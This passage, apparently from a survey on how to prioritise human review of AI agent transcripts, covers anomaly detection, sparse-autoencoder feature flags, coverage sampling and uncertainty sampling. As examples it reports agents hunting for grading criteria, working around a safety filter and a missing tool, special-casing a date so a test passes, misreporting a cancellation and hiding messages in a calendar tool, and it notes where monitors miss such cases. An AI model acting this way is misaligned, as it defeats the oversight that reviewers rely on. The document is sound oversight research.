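A, B and C start tied. The verdict on A also moves B down the ranking, because they share a branch, so the reviewer opens C next instead of a second crash. The verdict on C is less helpful here, since it moves D to the top only because D was on the same side of the first cut. In a forest of 100 trees with different cuts, such accidents mostly average out, and the runs that rise furthest are those that resemble C in many ways.

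On standard test data, this feedback sometimes more than doubled the number of interesting records found in the same number of readings. On one group of data sets, one version of the method found slightly fewer interesting records than using no feedback, with an average difference of less than one record.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried the method on activity logs from three computers that a team of testers had attacked. The detector ranked processes, files and network connections. The table gives the average number of items an analyst would read up to and including the first malicious one. The random-reading column is calculated from the totals.

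| Computer | Items | Malicious | Random reading | Isolation forest | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137,000 | 42 | 3,200 | 43 | 3 |
| 2 | 372,000 | 51 | 7,200 | 62 | 8 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 51 | 1,500 | 41 | 21 |

This is the best evidence here that unusual records can be the ones that matter. On the second computer, about one item in 7,300 was malicious, which is close to the organisation's rate of one transcript in 10,000. Without feedback, the detector did more than a hundred times better than chance, and adding feedback eliminated most of the remaining reading.

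The test conditions favoured the method in some respects. Security experts had designed 20 sets of features for this sort of data, and a program with the right answers stood in for the analyst, so every verdict was correct. Many of the malicious items behaved quite normally, and the detector missed some of them. An analyst investigating a break-in needs to find only one malicious item, because it leads to the others. The organisation's 100 bad transcripts may be unrelated, so finding one may not lead to the rest.

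Reviewers sometimes mistakenly judge a transcript harmless, which lowers the priority of every transcript that resembles it. Even a correct verdict can lower the priority of misconduct that later occurs in similar circumstances. For example, if reviewers dismiss 50 runs in which a tool crashed, and an agent later responds to a crash by stealing another user's password, its transcript will start with a lower priority because it resembles the dismissed runs.

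In the *Anomaly detection in Fink* (2026) project, experts kept dismissing eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light. After retraining, most of these dropped out of the top of the ranking, as the experts wanted. Ranking a familiar anomaly lower is less of a worry in astronomy than in transcript review, because eclipsing binaries will still be harmless next year, while tool crashes that are harmless in an agent's transcripts now may not be later.

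### Alarm fatigue in security teams

Companies have long employed analysts to read alarms about possible computer break-ins. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security centres for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false but the team still had to look at them. The organisation's reviewers would be in the same position with their first scanner, whose precision is just under 1%.

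Fourteen of the 20 people surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But their estimates of how many alerts were real threats varied widely. One person said one in 100, and another said 50 in 200.

In the interviews, analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule has worked as designed but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One client sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses the same words. One team spent time on a large volume of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

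Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99% false positives among security alarms were benign triggers, meaning alarms that correctly detected something which turned out to be legitimate. If the same holds for agents, a more accurate detector would remove fewer false flags than its makers expect. For example, an authorised security test contains real attacks, and the transcript often doesn't record the authorisation.

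People may stop responding when there are so many alarms. In 2013, criminals stole card data from customers of the American retailer Target. A new detection system had found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism about alarms may have played a part. The analysts they interviewed found the work tedious and frustrating, but the interviews can't establish how many real attacks analysts dismiss as a result. The sample was also small and mostly British. An earlier study they cite found that analysts didn't regard false alarms as a major problem.

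Incentives can add to the number of doubtful alarms that people must review. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they forwarded such alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Reviewers of agent transcripts might do the same if missing a case would hurt them more than wasting a colleague's time.

Teams also cope with a noisy rule by writing exceptions to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. A detector that learns from verdicts could build up exceptions in the same way, but they would be spread over thousands of weights, where nobody can read them. An organisation could guard against this by letting old "harmless" verdicts expire.

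### Unusual activity inside the model

A detector can also use what happens inside the model while it writes a transcript. Anthropic did this while training Claude Mythos Preview and described the method in the model's 2026 system card, a report on its tests and behaviour. The company used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to become active when the model deals with a particular concept.

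The company chose the concepts in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and the model's awareness of being tested. An automated process found the matching features by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept. Researchers added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

The company periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's peak activity in each one. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was in the top 1% relative to a separate calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the company removed clusters where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. After a further filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

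This avoids some of the problems with ordinary anomaly detection. A crashing tool shouldn't activate a deception feature, even if it makes the transcript look odd. And because the threshold comes from a fixed set, misconduct that spreads would produce more flags rather than lower scores. But the search is no longer open-ended, since it finds only what somebody has put on the list.

Anthropic gives three examples. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active when the model got around a missing tool by running commands through a desktop application. In the third, the model had to delete files but lacked the tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing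 was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, and a scanner looking for failed or suspicious runs might well have missed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it internally represented as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions.

An active feature doesn't prove bad intent, so a reviewer still has to read the transcript to judge intent. In one coding session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model wrote a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. But output from a second tool, which translates internal activity into words, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate.

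The number of flagged transcripts can also grow quickly as features are added. On the organisation's million transcripts, one feature with a 1% threshold would flag about 10,000. Twenty unrelated features with the same threshold would flag about 180,000, or 18%, so the AI model that sorts them would have to do nearly all the selection. Using the peak value also favours long transcripts, because they have more chances to reach a high value.

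Anthropic's case studies are evidence, as it says, that the method can be useful, but they don't establish its recall. Someone would have to measure that on transcripts with known misconduct.

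## Should review be spread across every kind of behaviour?

A reviewer who works down an anomaly detector's list may read fifty crashed runs and no ordinary repairs. The alternative is to group similar transcripts and read some from every group, so that the transcripts people read represent the different kinds of behaviour in the whole collection. This goal is called coverage. It makes diversity, one of the nine criteria for an interesting pattern, a requirement for the reading list as a whole.

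An organisation can group some transcripts using only the records it already keeps, such as the task, the tools the agent used or the model version. Dubois and colleagues also suggest sampling transcripts with a range of lengths and scores, and including runs that hit an error or came close to a message limit. They also recommend including successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

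Transcripts can also be grouped by their text. *TraceDance* (2026) used an AI model to describe each of 20,000 agent sessions with one short phrase for its domain and another for its type of task. It then grouped the phrases' embeddings with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres and moves each centre to the average of its members. This produced 20 domains and 20 types of task. Combining the two would give up to 400 groups, and the hypothetical organisation could read two or three transcripts from each. If it also separated three model versions, it would have up to 1,200 groups but could read only 1,000 transcripts, so it can't divide them in every way that might matter.

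### How many to read from each group

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the transcripts into groups and draw at random from each one. They can read the same number from every group or a number proportional to the group's size.

Take 1,000 transcripts in groups of 900, 90 and 10, and a budget of 30 readings. The chance that a simple random draw includes at least one transcript from the smallest group is

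$$1-\binom{990}{30}\Big/\binom{1000}{30} \approx 26\%$$

Dividing readings in proportion to group size doesn't help, because the smallest group would get 0.3 of a reading. Giving each group ten readings covers the smallest group completely, but it cuts the chance of reading any one transcript in the largest group from 3% to about 1.1%.

| Method | Chance of seeing the smallest group at all | Chance of reading a given transcript in the smallest group | Chance of reading a given transcript in the largest group |
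|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| One per group, then 27 at random | 100% | 12% | 2.8% |
| Ten per group | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |

If a single bad transcript is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, all three methods have a 3% chance of finding it. Reviewing ten transcripts per group does better only if the smaller groups contain more than their share of misconduct. That is plausible for unfamiliar kinds of work, but an organisation would have to check it on its own transcripts.

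Guaranteeing that at least one transcript is read from each group barely reduces the number read from the largest group, and it ensures that someone has looked at every kind of behaviour. But one transcript is weak evidence about a group whose members differ a lot.

### Choosing transcripts that represent the others

A program can also pick a representative set directly from the distances between transcripts, without forming groups first. In k-centre selection, it looks for the *k* transcripts that leave no other transcript far from a chosen one. If *V* is the collection, *S* the chosen set and *d* the distance, the problem is

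$$\min_{|S|\le k}\; \max_{v\in V}\; \min_{s\in S}\, d(v,s)$$

Facility location instead adds up how well the chosen set represents each transcript, measured by its similarity to the closest chosen one:

$$F(S)=\sum_{v\in V}\max_{s\in S}\,\text{sim}(v,s)$$

Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections, so programs usually build a set greedily, adding whichever transcript raises *F* the most at each step.

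In the example of 1,000 transcripts, suppose two transcripts have a similarity of 0.8 if they belong to the same group and 0.1 if they don't, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose there is also one more transcript, garbled by a broken tool, with a similarity of 0 to all the others. The table shows how much each candidate would add to *F*.

| Candidate from | First pick | Second pick | Third pick | Fourth pick |
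|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 900 | **730.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group of 90 | 163.2 | **63.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group of 10 | 107.2 | 7.2 | **7.2** | 0.2 |
| Garbled transcript | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The program takes one transcript from each group, largest first, and then the garbled one. After that, every remaining candidate adds 0.2. A common shortcut for k-centre selection repeatedly takes the transcript farthest from those already chosen, so it would pick the garbled transcript second. With a thousand different garbled transcripts, it could use the whole review budget on them. Harmless oddities cause the same problem for anomaly detectors.

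Greedy selection works well for facility location because of diminishing returns. A transcript never adds more value to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. Functions with this property are called submodular. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) cites a 1978 proof by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best achievable value if such a function is also never negative and never decreases as the set grows.

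The argument is short. Let *F*\* be the best value that any *k* transcripts can reach. Adding all *k* of those transcripts to the current set would close the whole gap between its value and *F*\*. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close 1/*k* of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most

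$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k F^* \;\le\; \frac{F^*}{e} \;\approx\; 0.37\,F^*$$

The guarantee is tight, according to *The One-way Communication Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (2020), and greedy selection often does better in practice. In the example, greedy selection finds the best possible set.

But the guarantee applies only to *F*, which doesn't measure misconduct. The first three picks already reach 99% of the highest *F* that 30 readings could achieve. If one of the 900 similar runs contains misconduct that its text barely shows, reading it adds 0.2 to *F*, the same as reading any of the others.

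The method also takes a lot of computation. It needs roughly one evaluation per transcript for each pick, which would be a billion evaluations for the hypothetical organisation, and each evaluation compares one candidate with a million transcripts. The organisation would have to shrink the collection first, perhaps by drawing a random sample or running the selection separately within k-means groups.

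### Two studies of representative tasks

Two research teams have each used transcripts of past runs to choose a small set of tasks that represents a whole benchmark, so that new software agents don't have to attempt every task.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to tell whether a change to an agent made it better or worse using only a subset of benchmark tasks. It uses 31,779 transcripts from 58 runs and tries subsets of 5% to 30% of the tasks. The best method first groups tasks by how often earlier runs solved them. It then removes words such as "passed" that reveal the result, embeds the transcripts, and picks the tasks closest to the average of each group.

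With 10% of the tasks, the method's estimate of the share of tasks solved was typically off by 4.3 percentage points when the model changed and 4.0 when the whole agent framework changed. Its worst errors were around 9 points, while an unlucky random draw from the same groups could be off by 15 or 16.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from grouping by past results. Drawing at random within these groups cut the error by 31% to 51% compared with a simple random draw. Choosing the most typical transcripts cut it by a further 3% to 11% in the small subsets. Grouping tasks by software project hardly helped. At 10%, facility location and farthest-point selection within the groups were no better on average than random draws.

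*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for predicting an agent's score and rank on four versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The method adapts item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. An AI model summarises past transcripts, and the summaries help estimate which tasks would reveal most about an agent's ability. The method then selects such tasks from every level of difficulty.

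After running 10% of the tasks, the method predicted scores with an average error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the best of seven other methods. Choosing the most informative tasks without spreading them across difficulty levels raised the error to 17.6 points. Leaving the summaries out of the selection step raised it from 4.1 to only 5.4 points.

Neither study tested whether its subset contained misconduct. A benchmark score is an average, and typical runs determine most of it. In the hypothetical organisation, the 100 bad transcripts could change an average success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a subset that left out all of them could still predict the score almost perfectly. Ayyad and colleagues acknowledge that picking typical runs may miss unusual failures. For new agent designs, they suggest a version that reserves 10% of the subset for the most unusual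 runs.

In the studies, grouping tasks by past results worked well because past results are closely related to future results, while grouping them by software project helped little because the project is not. An organisation doesn't know in advance which ways of dividing transcripts are related to misconduct, so sorting them by customer or subject may help as little as sorting tasks by project did.

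### Grouping by subject or by conduct

Ordinary text embeddings tend to put transcripts about the same subject together. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. The ordinary embeddings separated the solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting objects. Embeddings that accept instructions did much the same, even when instructed to represent the style of reasoning.

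The difference also affects searches. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about such loops, while their method returned a text that repeated itself. A reviewer using ordinary embeddings to look for deceptive agents could similarly get transcripts of an honest agent editing an article about fraud.

Their method runs the text through another language model and describes it by that model's sparse-autoencoder features, like those Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, so it needs no access to the agent's own model. When the researchers kept only the features labelled as being about reasoning, the solutions fell into groups by style. But the texts had to be shorter than 2,048 tokens, and agent transcripts can be hundreds of times longer.

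Duan and colleagues found a similar bias in their summaries of agent runs, which closely resembled the task description. The average distance between summaries of two runs of the same task was 0.158 if one run passed and the other failed, and about 0.153 if both had the same result. This is probably partly because the summaries were meant to describe the task and leave out any judgement of success.

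The text of a run can still reveal how it went. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) embedded every action and response separately and compared only runs of the same task. Simple classifiers, each trained on about 33 labelled runs, predicted which other runs had succeeded. The best classifier in each test ranked a random success above a random failure 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the test. So it helps to group transcripts by task and look for differences within each group. However, the classifiers needed examples of both outcomes, and an organisation may have no examples of the misconduct it hopes to find.

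Features that describe actions instead of words may do better. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) converted the tool calls in 143,209 transcripts into a common list of actions, such as searching, reading, editing and testing. It then described each agent with eight numbers, including how much the agent explored, read, wrote and tested, how often it switched tools, and how often it finished without checking its changes.

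These profiles were distinctive. An agent's profile from one set of software projects was closest to the same agent's profile from a different set 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Differences in the tasks may have made the agents easier to tell apart. Each profile also averaged over many runs, and a single transcript is much noisier. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses 16 such features to group agents but not individual runs, on the grounds that no single run provides a stable fingerprint.

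The order of actions could be useful too. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses 211 features, which record how often each kind of behaviour occurs, which kinds occur together, which kinds follow which, and how far into the run each one occurs. Features like these could distinguish agents that ask for approval before deleting files from agents that delete files and only explain afterwards.

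They would not separate the agent that wrote a special rule for 29 February 2028 from an honest one, because it took the same steps and differed only in what its two new lines do.

An AI judge might notice a behaviour if asked a suitable question about it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such questions by comparing runs of the same task, which kept the subject constant. Three people each spent more than 20 hours reviewing 408 transcripts, and three AI models reviewed them too. This produced 23 aspects of behaviour, such as whether an agent that can't meet all of a user's requirements says so or quietly changes one. An AI judge's labels matched the human majority label 83.5% of the time. But asking about all 23 aspects separately for a million transcripts would take 23 million judgements, and the judge's mistakes would affect any groups built from its answers.

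### What coverage finds

Coverage is most useful when reviewers want to discover new kinds of behaviour. Suppose the organisation sorts its million transcripts into 200 groups and reviewers read five from each. If forty agents have begun passing messages through a calendar tool, and their transcripts form their own group, the reviewers are certain to see five of them. If they instead read 1,000 transcripts at random, they would have only a 4% chance of seeing any.

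If the grouping puts those 40 transcripts among 50,000 others about scheduling meetings, five readings have about a 0.4% chance of including one, which is ten times worse than reading at random. Whether reviewers are certain to see the 40 transcripts or almost certain to miss them therefore depends on a grouping that nobody designed with them in mind.

Reviewers can look for such mixed groups. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups individual steps, so one strange action doesn't disappear into the average of a long run. An AI agent then examines steps from the centre and edge of each group, along with a varied selection. If the steps at the edge show a different activity from those at the centre, the agent splits the group. Dar concedes that grouping long text is hard, partly because steps can contain long blocks of irrelevant code.

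The way a program merges items can also create mixed groups. *Global CoT analysis* grouped steps from models' written reasoning, at first by merging any two that were similar enough. Long chains of merges produced groups whose first and last members had almost nothing in common. Requiring each new step to resemble every member of its group reduced the problem.

Groups also go out of date. Systems like Dar's save work by assigning new steps to the closest existing group, so new misconduct may land in an old group that reviewers already consider harmless. An organisation that relies on coverage to find new misconduct should rebuild its groups regularly and read some of the transcripts that fit them worst.

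Coverage is less useful for the other aims of review. It can help check a scanner, because reading unflagged transcripts from every group may reveal a whole kind of misconduct that the scanner misses. Reviewers can also use these readings to estimate how common misconduct is, but only if they weight the readings to correct for unequal chances of selection. Coverage is a poor guide for stopping harm, because a group of runs that format spreadsheets gets as many readings as a group of runs that delete databases.

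Spreading review across every kind of behaviour works least well when one bad run sits among many similar ones. An agent that copies a customer's data during a routine backup may produce a transcript almost identical to those of 50,000 harmless backups. Reviewers who read five transcripts from that group have a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the bad one, and choosing five representative backups would not improve their chances. To find it, they need a scanner that recognises the copying or some other reason to suspect that run. If the organisation read only one transcript from each of the 200 groups, it would have 800 readings left for following up such suspicions.

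## Should people read the cases a scanner is unsure about?

Reviewers could read some of the transcripts that are hardest for a scanner to classify. Machine-learning researchers call this uncertainty sampling. It is a form of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label so that a model can learn more from fewer labels. According to *LLM on a Budget* (2025), uncertainty sampling is the most widely used active learning strategy because it is simple and efficient. But it was designed to improve a classifier, and the transcripts most useful for that may contain little misconduct.

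### Margin, entropy and disagreement

A scanner can assign a probability $p_i$ to each possible verdict on a transcript. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means a lot of doubt. Entropy, which De Bie's method maximises, is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and it is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the verdicts.

Margin and entropy always put transcripts in the same order when a scanner has only two verdicts, but they can differ when it has more. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner had four categories. If it gave one transcript probabilities of 50%, 48%, 1% and 1%, and another 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the first would be more uncertain by margin (2 points against 30) and the second more uncertain by entropy (1.8 bits against 1.1). The first transcript would help the team draw the line between two categories, while the second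 may show behaviour that none of the four describes well.

Reviewers can also look for transcripts on which several scanners, or several runs of one scanner, disagree. *DALL* (2026) lists disagreement among the usual criteria in active learning. If three scanners all score a transcript 0.5, it may be ambiguous, perhaps because the user never made clear whether the agent could delete old files. A person would then have to guess too, and the label would do little to improve the scanners. Scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 have the same average, but at least one scanner is badly wrong, and reading the transcript can show which. Disagreement is also useful when a scanner rarely gives middling scores, as METR found with its monitors.

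### Three transcripts, three reasons to read

Suppose a scanner gives three transcripts these probabilities of misconduct:

| Score | Margin | Entropy | Read it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.19 bits | stop an incident |
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.00 bits | improve the scanner |
| 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.19 bits | look for misses |

The first transcript probably contains misconduct that someone can still act on, though the possible harm matters as well as the score. The third is probably harmless, but it is the only one that could reveal misconduct the scanner failed to flag. The first and third transcripts have the same margin and entropy, so someone who read the most uncertain transcripts first would leave both until last.

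Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, shows why the scanner learns most from the second transcript. Each label changes the classifier's weights in proportion to the gap between the label (1 for misconduct, 0 for harmless) and *p*, the predicted probability of misconduct. If the probabilities are right, the average gap is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 0.06 for a score of 0.97 or 0.03, and about 0.50, more than eight times as large, for a score of 0.52.

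*TRACE* (2026) found a modest benefit from choosing records by entropy rather than at random. It trained a classifier to identify the causes of failures, using examples chosen from 1,342 records of people and AI systems working together. The classifier reached the same quality with 300 labels chosen by entropy as with 400 chosen at random. After that, more labels hardly helped with either method.

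Even a modest improvement in the scanner could justify having the hypothetical organisation read doubtful cases. If it spent 300 of its 1,000 weekly readings on them, it would find about seven bad transcripts that week instead of ten. If the new labels halved the scanner's false alarm rate to 0.5%, 1,000 random flags would contain about 19 bad transcripts instead of ten. The organisation would then make up the loss within a week, although *TRACE* doesn't show that 300 labels can halve the rate.

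### When doubt is a poor guide

Uncertainty sampling depends on calibration. A scanner is calibrated if 52% of the transcripts it scores 0.52 are in fact bad. Suppose its developers calibrated it on a test set in which half the transcripts were bad. At a base rate *b*, the real probability *p′* follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

if bad and harmless transcripts otherwise look as they did in the test. At the organisation's base rate of 0.01%, only about one in 9,200 transcripts scored 0.52 would be bad, and one in 310 of those scored 0.97. The transcripts with an even chance of being bad would score about 0.9999. Reviewers who read those closest to 0.5 would see almost nothing but harmless transcripts, and the scanner would learn little from them. Correcting the scores wouldn't change their order from highest to lowest, but it would completely change which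 ones are closest to the middle.

Rare cases cause problems even without this error. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts CVs for a committee, simulated uncertainty sampling with budgets of 12 to 120 labels. The method selected only one top-tier CV, and 82% of its selections were irrelevant. The committee's total effort came to 82% of the pool, compared with 69% after random labelling and 65% with no labels. Part of the problem was a rule that kept mixing in the tool's original scores while one class was scarce among the labels. Removing that rule closed most of the gap on one measure of agreement. But uncertainty sampling was the only method that never dropped a relevant CV.

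A scanner can also be confidently wrong. If it scores a bad transcript 0.03, the gap between label and prediction is 0.97, so that label would correct the scanner more than almost any other. Uncertainty sampling won't select the transcript because its score is so close to 0. In one test for *trajectory-judge* (2026), an agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription, though nothing in the record mentioned one. An AI judge reviewed all six steps and rated the run clean with a confidence of 0.92. Running the judge again won't reveal the error if it makes the same mistake every time.

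### Confident errors in financial answers

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how often models make confident errors and tested whether the models' internal activity can reveal those errors. Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered about 6,100 numerical questions on company filings from the FinQA dataset. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight repeat attempts all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

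Wang then compared ways to choose which answers a person should check. Output-based policies use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or its reply when asked whether its answer is true. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead. The table shows the share of confident errors reviewers would catch by checking 20% of all answers.

| Model | Asking whether the answer is true | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
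|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

Random checking would catch 20% of the confident errors. The output-based policies barely beat that for Qwen and Gemma, and did much worse for Llama. Llama gave inconsistent answers to nearly two-thirds of the questions, and checking those questions used up the budget. The probes did better at catching confident errors but still missed 60% to 74% of them.

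Wang gives 95% intervals for the gains across all errors, confident or not. For Qwen, the probe on the answer caught 7.5 percentage points more errors than asking the model whether its answer was true (interval 3.4 to 11.6), and for Gemma it caught 12.0 points more (7.6 to 16.6). For Llama, it only matched the combined output signals. On TAT-QA, a smaller collection of financial questions, the gains were between 0 and 7 points, with intervals of about 12 points either way, so there may have been no gain.

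The probes also depended on the task. When Wang trained a probe on one collection and tested it on the other, it usually did worse than the model's own output signals. An organisation with an open-weight scanner could treat each verdict as an answer and train a probe to find the wrong ones. But people would first have to find many wrong verdicts to train it on. Wang had at least 1,800 wrong answers for each model. A 20% review budget is also 200 times the organisation's budget of 0.1%.

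### When criteria conflict

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prioritize judgments for review when errors were less common. They used HUMAINE, a data set in which people compared two AI systems on four criteria, such as communication style and safety, and named an overall winner. A fixed rule weighted the criteria equally and picked a winner from the scores. In 487 of 26,710 later judgments, the rule and the person picked opposite winners.

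The table shows the share of those 487 errors that a reviewer would see under each priority. The last two priorities were learned from 18,674 earlier judgments, while the others were based on only the four scores.

| Judgments to read first | 1% budget | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Smallest margin | 3% | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| Any conflict between criteria | 5% | 27% | 54% | 64% |
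| No clear winner under some allowed weighting | 6% | 32% | 55% | 60% |
| Any conflict, then smallest margin | 6% | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| Score pattern with most past errors | 14% | 38% | 59% | 75% |
| Highest risk predicted by logistic regression | 13% | 43% | 60% | 76% |

Margin does poorly at small budgets because it doesn't measure conflict between criteria. The margin is 0.25 if one criterion favours the first system and the other three are tied, but also if two favour the first system, one favours the second and one is tied. Only in the second case could a different weighting of the criteria remove the winner. Pan and colleagues allowed each criterion a weight between 20% and 40%, and 2,222 judgments had no clear winner under at least one such weighting. Reading all of these would use a budget of 8.3% and catch 54% of the errors. Reading the same number of judgments with the smallest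 margins would catch 27%, a difference of 27 points (interval 20 to 33 after correction for multiple comparisons).

At that budget, the learned priorities were no better at catching these errors. They were clearly better when Pan and colleagues also counted cases where the rule picked a winner but the person saw a tie. At a budget of 1%, they caught about twice as many of the 487 errors as the best other method. The organisation can read only 0.1% of its transcripts, so records of its scanner's past errors may be more useful than the scanner's current uncertainty.

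The judgments came from a formula applied to human scores, not from an AI judge. The comparison therefore supports looking for conflicts between criteria, but it doesn't test whether an AI model's confidence predicts its mistakes.

### From image classifiers to agents

Earlier research on choosing tests for neural networks more strongly supports selecting cases by uncertainty. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 ways of finding inputs that a network misclassifies. They used three image collections and a set of film reviews, and repeated the experiments on 100 separately trained models.

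Some methods measured neuron coverage, or how much of the network's range of internal activity the tests trigger. Others measured surprise, or how far the network's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on the training data. The simplest measured uncertainty using only the output probabilities. A random order scores about 50%, and higher scores mean that errors appear earlier. The uncertainty methods scored 68% to 98%, the best surprise method scored 58% to 92%, and most coverage methods did little better than random. Subtracting the highest probability from 1 worked as well as the more elaborate uncertainty formulas.

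The benefit was much smaller when Weiss and Tonella used the selected inputs to retrain the networks. Selecting by uncertainty improved accuracy over random selection by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and often by almost nothing.

Finding a classifier's errors is also different from finding misconduct. Nearly all the errors of the organisation's first scanner are false alarms, so a method that found them perfectly would fill the review budget with harmless transcripts.

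*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify code. Confidence and margin were again the most reliable measures for finding errors, while surprise measures were generally better for estimating overall accuracy. In one task, detecting security flaws, 200 randomly chosen cases contained about 77 errors, while the 200 chosen by the best uncertainty measure contained about 95. The study did not cover tasks in which a model writes code or text.

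*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 measures of an agent's uncertainty in a classifier to identify whole runs that failed. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, the classifier rated the failed run as more likely to have failed up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Doubt in a long transcript

Results on single answers carry over only partly to long transcripts. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step while researching difficult questions. Confidence at the end of a run distinguished success from failure 85% of the time by the same measure, but halfway through, no signal exceeded 60%. Agents often abandoned a line of search, so their earlier confidence was about an approach they had since dropped. In one run, confidence fell from 70% to 55% before the agent found the right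 person and finished at 95%. The final confidence could help choose which finished runs to read, but earlier values would be a poor basis for stopping a run early.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence in each step also doesn't determine confidence in the whole run. Suppose each of 50 steps is correct 99% of the time. About 60% of runs are error-free if the errors are independent, but 99% are if the errors all occur in the same runs. In their experiments, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. *TRACER* (2026) adds that a model's confidence in its words can stay high while the agent repeats itself or misuses tools.

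Averaging can also hide a scanner's uncertainty about one part of a long transcript. If the scanner scores 100 parts separately, giving 99 of them 0.03 and one 0.52, the average is 0.035 and the transcript looks safe. Reporting the most uncertain part would keep that uncertainty visible and show the reviewer where to look, but it would favour long transcripts, as Anthropic's peak feature values do.

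The agent studies tested whether uncertainty predicts task failure, which is different from misconduct. The agent that wrote a special rule for 29 February 2028 had good reason to be confident that the test would pass, and the test did pass.

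## How should harm, reading time and the reviewer's own accuracy affect the order?

Ranking transcripts by how unsure a scanner is about them ignores how much harm each one might reveal and how long it takes to read. In an hour, a reviewer could read six short transcripts that probably contain minor misconduct, or one long transcript that has a small chance of containing a disaster. To choose between them, the hypothetical organisation has to estimate how much harm each option would prevent.

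### Harm prevented per minute

The estimate has five terms. *p* is the probability that the transcript contains misconduct, and *L* is the loss if it does. *q* is the chance that a reviewer who reads the transcript recognises the misconduct. *s* is the share of the loss that someone can still prevent by acting on it, and *t* is the reading time in minutes. The value of a minute's reading is then

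$$v = \frac{p\,L\,q\,s}{t}$$

Suppose an agent in transcript A has probably deleted files from an internal project, and staff could restore about half of them. In transcript B, there is a slight chance that an agent gave itself lasting access to a payment system. If it did, most of the harm has yet to happen, but the signs are scattered across a long transcript. The losses are in thousands of dollars.

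| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misconduct (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Loss if it is real (*L*) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer recognises it (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of the loss still preventable (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reading time in minutes (*t*) | 10 | 60 |
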